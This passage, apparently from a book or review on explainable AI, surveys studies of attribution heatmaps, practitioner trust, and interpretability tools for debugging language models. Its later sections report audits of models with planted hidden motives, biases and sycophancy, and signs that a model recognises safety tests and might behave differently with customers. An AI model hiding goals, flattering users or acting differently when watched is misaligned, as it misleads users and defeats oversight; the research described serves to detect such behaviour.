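Here *f(z)* is the original model's output for an altered copy *z*, and *g(z′)* is the simple model's output for the same copy, where *z′* records only which words remain. The weight *π* makes errors count more on copies close to the original input *x*. The last term, *Ω*, penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and his co-authors used it to limit the number of words in an explanation.

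The explanation can mislead if the model doesn't behave like a simple sum even near the input. It can also miss a feature that the altered copies don't vary. Greying out patches of a photograph, for example, won't reveal that a model calls it "retro" because of its sepia tone.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on messages from two online discussion groups, and it correctly classified 94% of the held-out test messages. The explanation method LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. The test messages had the same quirk, so measuring accuracy on them couldn't reveal the problem.

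### Wolves, horses and aeroplanes

In the best-known demonstration of LIME, researchers deliberately trained a faulty model to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image.

In one experiment, 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten predictions from a model that classified pictures as wolves or huskies. The model got two wrong, a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again.

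| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as something it might use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably directed students to the snow. But no comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, and nearly half the students had thought of snow before they saw any explanations. The fault was also easy to recognise, because people know that snow isn't part of a wolf.

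*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), by Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, describes a fault that nobody had planted. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around him.) The paper compares two image classifiers that both scored well on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. For horse pictures, the heatmaps of one classifier, a neural network, highlighted the horse and rider, while those of the other, an older type of model, highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a small tag giving the photograph's source.

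The researchers then tested their suspicion by changing the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older model became much less likely to classify them as horses, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model classified it as a horse instead of a car.

Inspecting heatmaps one by one is slow, so a program also sorted them into groups with similar patterns. It sorted the older model's heatmaps for horse pictures into four groups. One showed a horse and rider, one showed hurdles and other riding scenery, and two showed the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide pictures.

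The sorting also exposed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they looked through its heatmaps by hand. The network accepts only square pictures, so they had padded the others. On aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to recognise aeroplanes by it. Its output changed a lot when they padded the pictures differently.

### Faults planted on purpose

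Successes like these don't show how often explanations miss a fault, because nobody knows what else was wrong with the models. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) therefore planted several kinds of fault in image classifiers and checked whether 15 attribution methods revealed them. They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw pictures, the predicted breeds and heatmaps from three of the methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale.

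| Planted fault | Did the heatmaps reveal it? | What the testers did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Mostly recommended the model |
| Background gives away the answer | Yes | Were unsure |
| Some training pictures have wrong labels | Not reliably | Rejected the model |
| Random numbers replace trained weights | Not with some methods | Rejected the model |
| Pictures unlike those in training | Not reliably | Rejected the model |

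To introduce a background fault in one classifier, the researchers put every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The classifier could then tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time in pictures with no animal, and the heatmaps correctly emphasised the background. To introduce a label fault, the researchers mislabelled 10% of the training pictures. The heatmap for a mislabelled picture looked much the same as when the model had learned from the correct label.

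Some methods also produced almost the same heatmap after the researchers replaced the weights in the model's upper layers with random numbers. Such a heatmap can't reflect much of what those layers learned. These methods include some variants of the one Lapuschkin and colleagues used, so it is a good idea to confirm a finding by changing the picture, as they did.

The testers had the most trouble with reliance on backgrounds, the one fault that the heatmaps revealed well. Their median ratings for the model with this fault were 2, 2 and 3 with the three methods, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for the sound model. Most of them noted that the heatmap did not highlight the part they expected, but some still recommended the model. They rejected the other faulty models mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, which they could see without a heatmap. Every tester saw heatmaps, so the study can't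 show whether the heatmaps made any difference.

Developers also need to know which attribution method to use, and the common test of faithfulness, erasing the features that a method ranks highest, can mislead them. In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) give an example from a model that looks for security flaws in program code. Removing the fifth of the words that either of two methods ranked highest lowered the model's score by about 72%, but removing a random fifth lowered it by 88%. They propose gradually teaching a model to respond to a planted pattern and checking whether the explanations shift towards the pattern as the model learns it. They report that debugging works much better with methods that do well on such tests.

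### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

Researchers who plant faults in a model for an experiment know what to look for, but an engineer who receives a finished model usually doesn't. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who has to approve a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays but doesn't know that it relies on a tag that a hospital puts on its images.

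To test whether explanations help a user find faults in a model, researchers trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog pictures in which one class always came with a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They checked that each model had learned to rely on this signal by adding it to pictures that the model had put in another class. They called a model faulty if this switched its answer to the signal's class more than 85% of the time.

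A faulty model's heatmap highlights the tag when the engineer looks at a picture that has it. But heatmaps did not reliably reveal the blurred backgrounds, even to someone looking for them. Sound models' heatmaps also partly highlighted the tag, which raised false alarms.

If the engineer only has pictures without the tag, no heatmap can mark the tag. The researchers measured how similar a faulty model's heatmaps for such pictures were to a sound model's. For three of the four methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is mostly weak by their own rule of thumb, so the fault did change the heatmaps. But an engineer who has only the faulty model has no heatmaps from a sound model to compare them with.

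They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. They warned only some of these people about possible spurious signals. Besides heatmaps, they tried concept scores, which measure how much the output depends on a concept that the user names, and lists of the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

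| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw no explanation tended to recommend the faulty model, while those who saw one were neutral about it. Explanations therefore made people more doubtful about the faulty model, but those who saw the influential training pictures were just as doubtful about the sound one. Only the group with both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model, and someone has to name the suspicious concept before it can be scored.

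Explanations are therefore better at confirming a suspected fault than at discovering one that nobody suspects. Lapuschkin and colleagues did discover the blue borders, which nobody had suspected, but they could do so because the borders were visible and they analysed the collection that contained them. The imagined engineer saw only pictures without the tag.

The rarer the signal, the more pictures the engineer has to inspect. If a fifth of the horse pictures carry a tag, a random sample of ten will include at least one tag 89% of the time. If one picture in a hundred carries a tag, she would need about 300 pictures for a 95% chance of seeing one. She would also have to recognise the signal as a problem, and some signals look harmless, such as a blue border around an aeroplane.

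### What practitioners do with the plots

Professionals also miss faults that are visible in their plots. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people had high incomes. Five used SHAP plots, and six used a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For instance, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, as an analyst might to fill in missing values.

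This produced an obvious spike at 38 in the plots, but only four people questioned it. Another participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one person noticed that the data listed federal employees under three different names. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. They rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

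Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. One did not fully understand what SHAP values were but assumed the tool showed them for a reason.

Kaur and her co-authors then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw scrambled plots, in which the least important features appeared as the most important. These people were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, so the content of the plots did affect them. But they were no more likely to say that something was wrong with the data, the model or the tool, and they rated the model about as ready for use as the others did. Across all groups, about two thirds of people rated it as ready. Nobody in either study worked without a tool, so the results don't show whether the plots made people better or worse at finding faults.

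Engineers are the main readers of explanations in practice. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations. Of the eight uses of explanations they list, five were for engineers and three were for loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators. Feature attributions were the most common type of explanation, and nobody reported deploying an explanation of a whole model.

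Many organisations judged an explanation by whether it agreed with their experts' intuition. This is useful if a disagreement leads them to investigate the model. But if they instead choose an attribution method that agrees with the experts, they may hide a fault in the model. The choice of method can matter, since SHAP and LIME ranked the same features quite differently in Pratama and Tseng's 2026 credit model.

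### Turning a finding into a repair

The simplest repair is to delete the inputs the model shouldn't use. Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers to look at LIME's explanations of the classifier for atheism and Christianity and mark words that had nothing to do with either. The researchers removed those words, retrained the classifier and showed the new explanations to other workers. Three rounds of under four minutes each removed about 200 words. The retrained classifier did much better on web pages about religion, which the workers had never seen.

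*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that let users directly edit the reasons for its predictions. The program sorted messages into hockey and baseball by how typical each word was of either topic. It estimated this by counting how often the word occurred in a topic's training messages and adding a small starting number, usually 1. Users saw a bar for each word and topic, and dragging the bar up raised the starting number, as if the training messages had contained the word more often. Users could also add and remove words.

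The program began with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones. The study gave 77 people 30 minutes to improve it. Forty of them saw the explanations and could edit them or label messages, while the other 37 could only label messages. The table shows the results as F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls if the program puts messages in the wrong topic or misses messages that belong in a topic.

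| | Could edit the reasons | Could only label messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with a short list of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Editing helped when the program used a short list of words, and people who edited improved the program more with each action. But the best score came from people who saw no explanations and labelled almost four times as many messages. That score comes from a later analysis that ignored the word edits and let the program learn from every word in the labelled messages. So explaining a correction is most useful where labels are scarce or expensive, as when a bank can't quickly get more records of repaid loans.

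Deleting a feature is harder in pictures, where the misleading part may be in a different place each time. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had people's knowledge enter the training itself. A model learns by adjusting its weights *θ* to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. They used this loss:

$$L=-\sum_n\log p_{nc}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}A_{nd}\,S_{nd}^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2,\qquad S_{nd}=\sum_k\frac{\partial\log p_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}$$

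The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. The model gives example *n* a probability *p* of belonging to each class *k*, and the term is large when the probability for the correct class, *c*, is low.

The second term penalises wrong reasons. *A* is 1 if someone has marked feature *d* of example *n* as irrelevant, and 0 if not. *S* measures how much the logarithms of the model's probabilities would change if the value of that feature, *x*, changed slightly. Squaring makes a fall count as much as a rise. The model can therefore reduce this term only by becoming less sensitive to the marked features.

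The third term discourages large weights, which is a standard way to stop a model from fitting noise. The numbers *λ₁* and *λ₂* set how much the second and third terms matter.

*λ₁* is hard to choose. Developers usually choose such settings by accuracy on held-out data, but those data often contain the same spurious correlation, so this method would favour a model that exploits it. Ross and his co-authors recommend increasing *λ₁* until the first two terms are about equally large.

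One test of the method used pictures of handwritten digits, each with a small grey square in a random corner. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training but 55% in the test. The same network scored 96% on digits without squares. With the squares marked as irrelevant, the penalty raised the test score to that level.

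People don't have to mark every example. In a simpler task, marking 50 examples, or 0.2% of the data, was enough to change the rule the model learned, as long as every training batch included some of the marked examples.

Ross and colleagues also offer a method for when nobody knows what to mark. It trains one model, marks whatever that model relied on most, and trains another to avoid it. With the digits, the second model reached normal accuracy, though some later ones used the squares again. An expert then has to choose the model with the best reasons.

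Penalising a model for relying on one feature may also lead it to rely on a substitute. If Ana's bank penalised reliance on years of service, a model that also had data on pension contributions might use them to identify the civil servants. The developer would see that the model no longer relied on years of service and might think she had fixed the problem.

### Testing without an explanation

A developer can find many faults by measuring accuracy separately for different groups. Suppose the bank's model turns scores into chances of repayment, and the developer checks 1,000 past borrowers with long service:

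| Borrowers with long service | Number | Predicted to repay | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servants | 600 | 89% | 95% |
| Others | 400 | 89% | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 89% | 89% |

The prediction is correct overall but 9 points too high for borrowers who aren't civil servants. If those with short service also repaid 80% of the time, length of service doesn't help predict repayment in that group. The developer has found the fault and measured its size without an attribution.

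This test works only if the bank has recorded who its customers work for and the developer thinks to check it. A program can search many groups instead. Some data scientists told Bhatt and colleagues that they wanted help finding the kinds of input their models handled badly. But if the program tests 100 groups at the usual 5% threshold, about five will look faulty by chance, so the developer has to check its findings on other data.

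Data from a new source can reveal a fault that nobody has thought of. On held-out messages from the original groups, Ribeiro's faulty classifier scored 94.0%, and a version without many of the misleading words scored 88.6%. On the web pages about religion, the faulty one scored 57.3% and the cleaned one 69.0%. The web pages show which classifier is better, but not which words to delete. LIME shows those words, although finding them all may take several rounds.

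A developer who suspects that a model relies on a particular signal can add it to some inputs or remove it from others and see whether the model's answers change. Lapuschkin's team did this with an image of a Ferrari, and Adebayo's team used the method to decide which of their models were faulty. This is a more direct test than a heatmap because it measures how the signal affects the model's answers.

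Afroogh and his co-authors want to give up post hoc explanations for users but still accept them for debugging. That makes sense because a developer can check a suspicion by rerunning the model, which a loan officer usually can't do. But none of the experiments here compared developers who had explanations with developers who spent the same time on subgroup tests, so they don't show which approach finds more faults. The result may also differ for language models, because the groups to test are much harder to list when users can type almost anything.

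## Explanations for finding and fixing faults in language models

Suppose Ana's bank adds a chat assistant built on a language model, and the assistant sometimes praises customers' bad financial plans. The developer can't test it group by group, as she could the credit model. Most replies also have no single right answer to compare them with, so someone has to judge each one. She can ask the assistant why it praised a plan, but its answer may leave out what influenced the reply, just as a reasoning trace can.

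The cause may also lie outside the conversation. In August 2025, some people who wrote to Claude in English got Thai or Chinese characters back. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces this to a misconfigured server rather than a fault in the model. OpenAI's models, meanwhile, increasingly mentioned goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* attributes this to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally rewarded goblin metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. That is about 78 times the rate in other responses, so counting the mentions was enough to point to the right part of the training.

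Counting works when the fault is a word and the developer already suspects a group. Otherwise, she may want to look inside the model.

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called an *activation* and passes it to the next layer. A developer can record these lists but can't tell what the numbers mean just by looking at them.

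A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of patterns, using only a few at a time. Researchers call these patterns features, but they are inside the model, unlike the features in Ana's application, such as her income. In the bank's assistant, the autoencoder might rebuild one activation from five parts of a flattery pattern and two parts of a loan pattern, leaving all the others at zero. The patterns come without names, so a person or another language model has to label each one, usually by looking at the texts in which it is strongest.

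### Describing an activation in words

A *natural-language autoencoder* translates an activation into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built several at Anthropic. Each consists of two modules that start as copies of the model under study:

1. The *verbaliser* receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs describing it.
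2. The *reconstructor* reads only that description and tries to rebuild the activation.

Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The researchers report the result as

$$1-\frac{\text{average of }\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the rebuilt one and *h̄* is the average of all activations. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. The autoencoders for Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

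This score does not require the description to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained both modules on another Claude model's summaries of the texts that produced the activations. In early experiments without this step, some descriptions became garbled while the score rose.

The method helped researchers investigate a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. One prompt that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but that word doesn't seem to have caused the switch. The descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The researchers examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used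 it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

The model seemed to treat faint cues as evidence of the user's native language. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply that someone had forgotten to translate. A model could learn from such pairs to reply in another language when an English prompt has traces of that language. The researchers searched the training data and found such pairs.

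### How often the descriptions are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their autoencoders' descriptions also contained many false claims about the text, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any finding by another method.

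In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured confabulation in the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for openly available models. Depending on the model, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the descriptions' claims. In one example, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description offered Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The measure is strict, because a correct remark about what the model was about to write could count as unsupported. The descriptions also carried real information, since a language model that saw only the description correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about features of the text such as its topic or tense.

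Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, shows why a good reconstruction score can't rule out false descriptions. Suppose the verbaliser always wrote "Spanish" for Russian and "Russian" for Spanish, and the reconstructor had learned to swap them back. The score would be the same as if both had used the right words, but a developer would go looking for the wrong training data. (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar argument, that the score shows only that the text has enough information to rebuild the activation.)

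Denamganaï also tested whether a reader could use the descriptions to pick the true account of a conversation from similar but false ones. A language model reading the descriptions scored 12% for one model and about 25% for another, where 0% means the evidence doesn't help and 100% means a perfect ranking. It scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. Other readers did much better at matching descriptions to the right conversation, which fits Anthropic's advice to trust the theme over the details.

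Better training can reduce errors in the descriptions that natural language autoencoders produce. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final training phase that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they applied the same rewards and penalties throughout training, false claims also fell, but apparently because the descriptions had become vague.

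### Estimating which features caused a bad answer

A description of an activation shows, at best, what information the model has at that point. It doesn't show whether the information affected the answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, developed a method at OpenAI that estimates this effect for the features of a sparse autoencoder. (They call the features latents.)

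The direct way to measure a feature's effect is to set it back to its average level and see whether the bad answer becomes less likely. But OpenAI typically uses an autoencoder with 2 million features, and each would need its own run. The method therefore estimates every effect from the slope of the model's loss, *L*, a number that is larger when the model finds the answer less likely:

$$\delta_{i,t}=-(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr)$$

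Here *aₜ* is the activation at token *t* of the prompt, *ā* is the average activation over many prompts, and *dᵢ* is the activation direction that corresponds to feature *i*. The gradient *gₜ* is the slope of the loss, so the first bracket measures how much the loss would change if the feature became slightly stronger. The second bracket measures how much stronger the feature is than usual. The negative of their product estimates how much the loss would rise if the feature went back to its average.

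Suppose the bank's assistant has praised a customer's plan to gamble with borrowed money. At one token of the prompt, a flattery feature has a strength of 5, compared with an average of 1, and the slope is −0.1. Then *δ* = 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. If *L* is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, lowering the feature to its average would cut that probability by about a third, since *e*^−0.4 is 0.67.

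The estimate is called first-order because it assumes that the slope stays the same from 5 down to 1. It can be badly wrong where the curve is flat, because a small change to the feature may make no difference there even though removing the feature entirely would.

A feature can also score highly because it makes any reply about loans more likely, good or bad. The method therefore compares a bad answer with a good answer to the same prompt. If the flattery feature scores 0.4 for the praise and −0.2 for a sensible warning, the difference is 0.6. The method averages these differences over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs of answers, then uses the averages to rank features for testing.

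Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried this on two faulty models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had begun to misbehave on other subjects too, and they compared 35 pairs of its answers. The other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they compared 148 pairs. They tested the 100 highest-ranked features for each model by *steering*, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes. Many features reduced the fault when weakened in the faulty model, or produced it when strengthened in a sound one. Fewer features worked when they were chosen simply by how much their strength differed between the faulty and sound models.

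The same feature ranked highest in both cases. It was linked to words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and the researchers named it the "provocative" feature. Strengthening it increased general misbehaviour by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature they tested. A developer might not have guessed that the two faults had anything in common.

The result doesn't explain why training made the feature influential, so it doesn't yet provide a fix. Strengthening a feature for extreme language might also make almost any model misbehave. Weakening features in the faulty model gives a developer better evidence, because it tests whether they contribute to the fault she is trying to fix.

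### Searching for planted behaviours

Researchers test how often such tools help by planting behaviours in language models and seeing whether an investigator can find them. Adebayo's team similarly planted faults in image classifiers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with one model, whose many odd habits all came from a single hidden motive. An automated investigator without access to the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural-language autoencoder, and in less than 3% without one. Sparse autoencoders didn't help. When the investigator could search only the early training data, searching worked well by itself and the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions added nothing.

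In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a bias or a tendency to agree with users who are wrong. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

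| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts that make the model write as the user | 53.2% |
| Varied openings for the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, a second language model wrote many different prompts and gave the investigator all the results. Versions where the investigator had to write the prompts itself were no better than chat.

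The tools that read or altered activations did worse than these prompting tools. On the models that were easiest to investigate, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on the hardest ones they lowered it by about 4 points. In one favourable case, chat alone revealed a model's bias on a policy question in 1 of 16 attempts. Features from a sparse autoencoder directed the investigator to the subject, and it succeeded in 8 of 16. But two of the prompting tools led to success in 15 of 16.

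Some tools produced useful evidence that the investigator failed to use. For one model with a fault in its programming, the features pointed to the format of competition problems, which was closely related to the fault, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed it. Honesty steering did harm because the model often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the investigator pursued them. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools.

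### Predicting what a change to the prompt will do

Planted behaviours may differ from faults that arise on their own. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in replies to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause.

In one case, a user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain a program with a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers named max and min. The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, max, and then adds min. If max is 10 and min is 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma wrongly described the range as 2 to 9 or something similar in 26 of 30 replies. When CHIVE renamed the two numbers a and b without changing the calculation, the error appeared in 1 of 30 replies. Other names that suggest a range, such as upper and lower, also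 triggered it.

The example shows how to judge an explanation by its *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well it helps someone predict the model's behaviour when the input changes. Someone told that the names misled the model would correctly predict that renaming will remove the error. If told instead that the model can't do the arithmetic, which also sounds plausible, they would wrongly expect the error to remain.

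Karvonen and colleagues used this standard to test three tools that read activations: the sparse autoencoder, the natural-language autoencoder and the *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about an activation. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. It did this either without a tool or with one of the three.

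None of the tools improved its predictions on either of two target models. They also did not help when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Scores range from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfectly separating true from false predictions. On Gemma, the tools changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the settings.

The outputs usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time. A planted behaviour is easier to spot because the activations may contain a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural fault is often in the prompt, among hundreds of other words, so its presence in the activations looks normal.

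Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the connection is missing from the activations altogether, because none of their improvements helped an autoencoder reveal whether a hint had caused a wrong answer. But in a similar test on two other models, Denamganaï found that a simple classifier could detect the hint's effect in the activation, even though the descriptions never mentioned the hint. In those models, the information was present but was lost in the translation into words.

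### Recovering a known rule

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested tools on decisions much like those of Ana's bank. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no by applying a hidden rule to ten facts, for instance about a car someone might buy. Each rule used one to four of the facts. When asked for their reasons, a third of the models gave the true rule and a third gave a false one. The rest had not learned to explain themselves.

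An investigator saw ten of the model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the others. The table shows the percentage it got right.

| Extra information | Model gives no explanation | Model explains truthfully | Model explains falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
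| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing, which follows influence between features | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

A truthful explanation was more useful than any tool. When the explanation was false or missing, only the two gradient methods helped, by about 3 to 5 points. The gains were larger for identifying which facts the rule used, because the investigator could know the right facts and still get a threshold wrong.

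Zhong and colleagues then examined what the tools' scores depended on. Whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in its relevance patching score. It accounted for 2% or less with the sparse autoencoder features and with a method that translates activations into likely next words. Those tools mostly detected which facts were in the prompt, whether or not the model used them. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar problem in ordinary conversations.

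The success of gradients does not necessarily support OpenAI's method, which also relies on them, because Zhong and colleagues used gradients to select the sparse autoencoder features in the table, and those features added nothing. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also compared good and bad answers and checked the features by steering, which may matter more than the gradient. Pando's models had only about 2 billion parameters, and their rules used facts that the prompt labelled clearly, so a larger model with a vaguer fault could give different results.

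### Why the case studies look better than the tests

Laboratories publish the cases in which a tool helped, so a reader can't tell how often the tools fail to help. The causes may also have been easier to find than they appear. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models a description of the language switching, but no activations, and asked for five possible causes. The mistranslated training data was among the first three guesses in all ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.1 and in six of ten by Claude Opus 4.5. For three other causes that Anthropic had found with its autoencoder, each model's first three guesses included the right answer in at least eight of ten attempts.

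The autoencoder's early references to Russian still provided evidence that guessing couldn't. They favored one suspicion over others, such as the idea that the word "vodka" had triggered the switch. But the researchers confirmed the cause by finding the faulty data, and a developer starting from a list of guesses could have run the same search.

None of the three benchmarks tests whether a tool can trace a natural fault back to the training data. AuditBench and Pando use planted behaviours, CHIVE's causes all lie in the prompt, and only CHIVE included a natural-language autoencoder. The tools may therefore still be useful for such searches, but their failures show that a developer should try cheaper methods first. A CHIVE investigation costs one or two dollars and ends with a measured effect. The main phase of training a natural-language autoencoder took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors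 for a model the same size as the one that misread randomNum, and the autoencoder's descriptions then need checking.

The case for using these tools is stronger when editing the prompt can't settle the question. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model behaved well in a safety test because it recognised the test, since it might then behave differently with customers. Anthropic's autoencoder found signs of such recognition on 26% of the problems in a popular coding test and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, the signs became less frequent, or at least no more frequent. But nobody can observe the true rate, and the method misses cases. In one test, the autoencoder detected the model's suspicion that it was being tested less often than the model stated it in writing, partly because the researchers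 sampled only 50 tokens from each long reply.

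## Explanations for holding AI decisions to account

A developer who doubts an explanation can change the input and run the model again, but an applicant refused by a bank may have only the refusal letter. The bank could also lose money or reputation if the applicant finds something wrong with the decision. An explanation for accountability therefore often has to work even though the people giving and receiving it have conflicting interests.

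The table lists the three purposes for which Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals, and a fourth that matters to a court or regulator, checking that the bank acted lawfully. Each requires different information:

| Purpose | Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the decision | Which facts counted? | The main factors in her score |
| Contest it | Was a fact or a rule wrong? | Her data as the bank recorded them, and how they counted |
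| Change the outcome next time | What would be enough? | A counterfactual about something she can change |
| Check that it was lawful | Does the bank treat some people worse without a good reason? | The model, and its results for many applicants |

An explanation that serves one purpose can hinder another. Suppose the bank recorded Ana's two late payments by mistake. The explanation that she would have got the loan if she had owed 32,500 is still true. But if she acts on it, she will spend months paying off 7,500, even though correcting the record would raise her score to 470 at once.

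### When the law requires reasons

The law requires people to give reasons for their decisions only in some cases. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) identifies three conditions for requiring them: the decision affects someone other than the person who made it, knowing whether it was wrong has some value, and there is a reason to suspect that it was. The bank's refusal to lend to Ana meets all three. She has lost a loan, the bank could still reverse its decision, and her colleague Ben got a loan with a lower income and the same debt.

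They argue that a useful explanation answers at least one of three questions: what the main factors in the decision were, whether changing a particular factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases ended differently. The bank can answer any of these without publishing its code, so they treat explanation and transparency as separate demands.

In court, the other side can also challenge the explanation. In a typical US job discrimination case, the employee first presents evidence that suggests discrimination. The employer then has to give a lawful reason for its decision, and the employee can try to show that this reason is a pretext. A false reason can count against the employer.

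Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend holding AI systems to about the same standard as people for now. They also note that a person can usually give reasons when asked, although poor memory or embarrassment may distort them. Embarrassment doesn't affect a model, and the bank can rerun it exactly, but only if it kept Ana's data and the version of the model that scored her.

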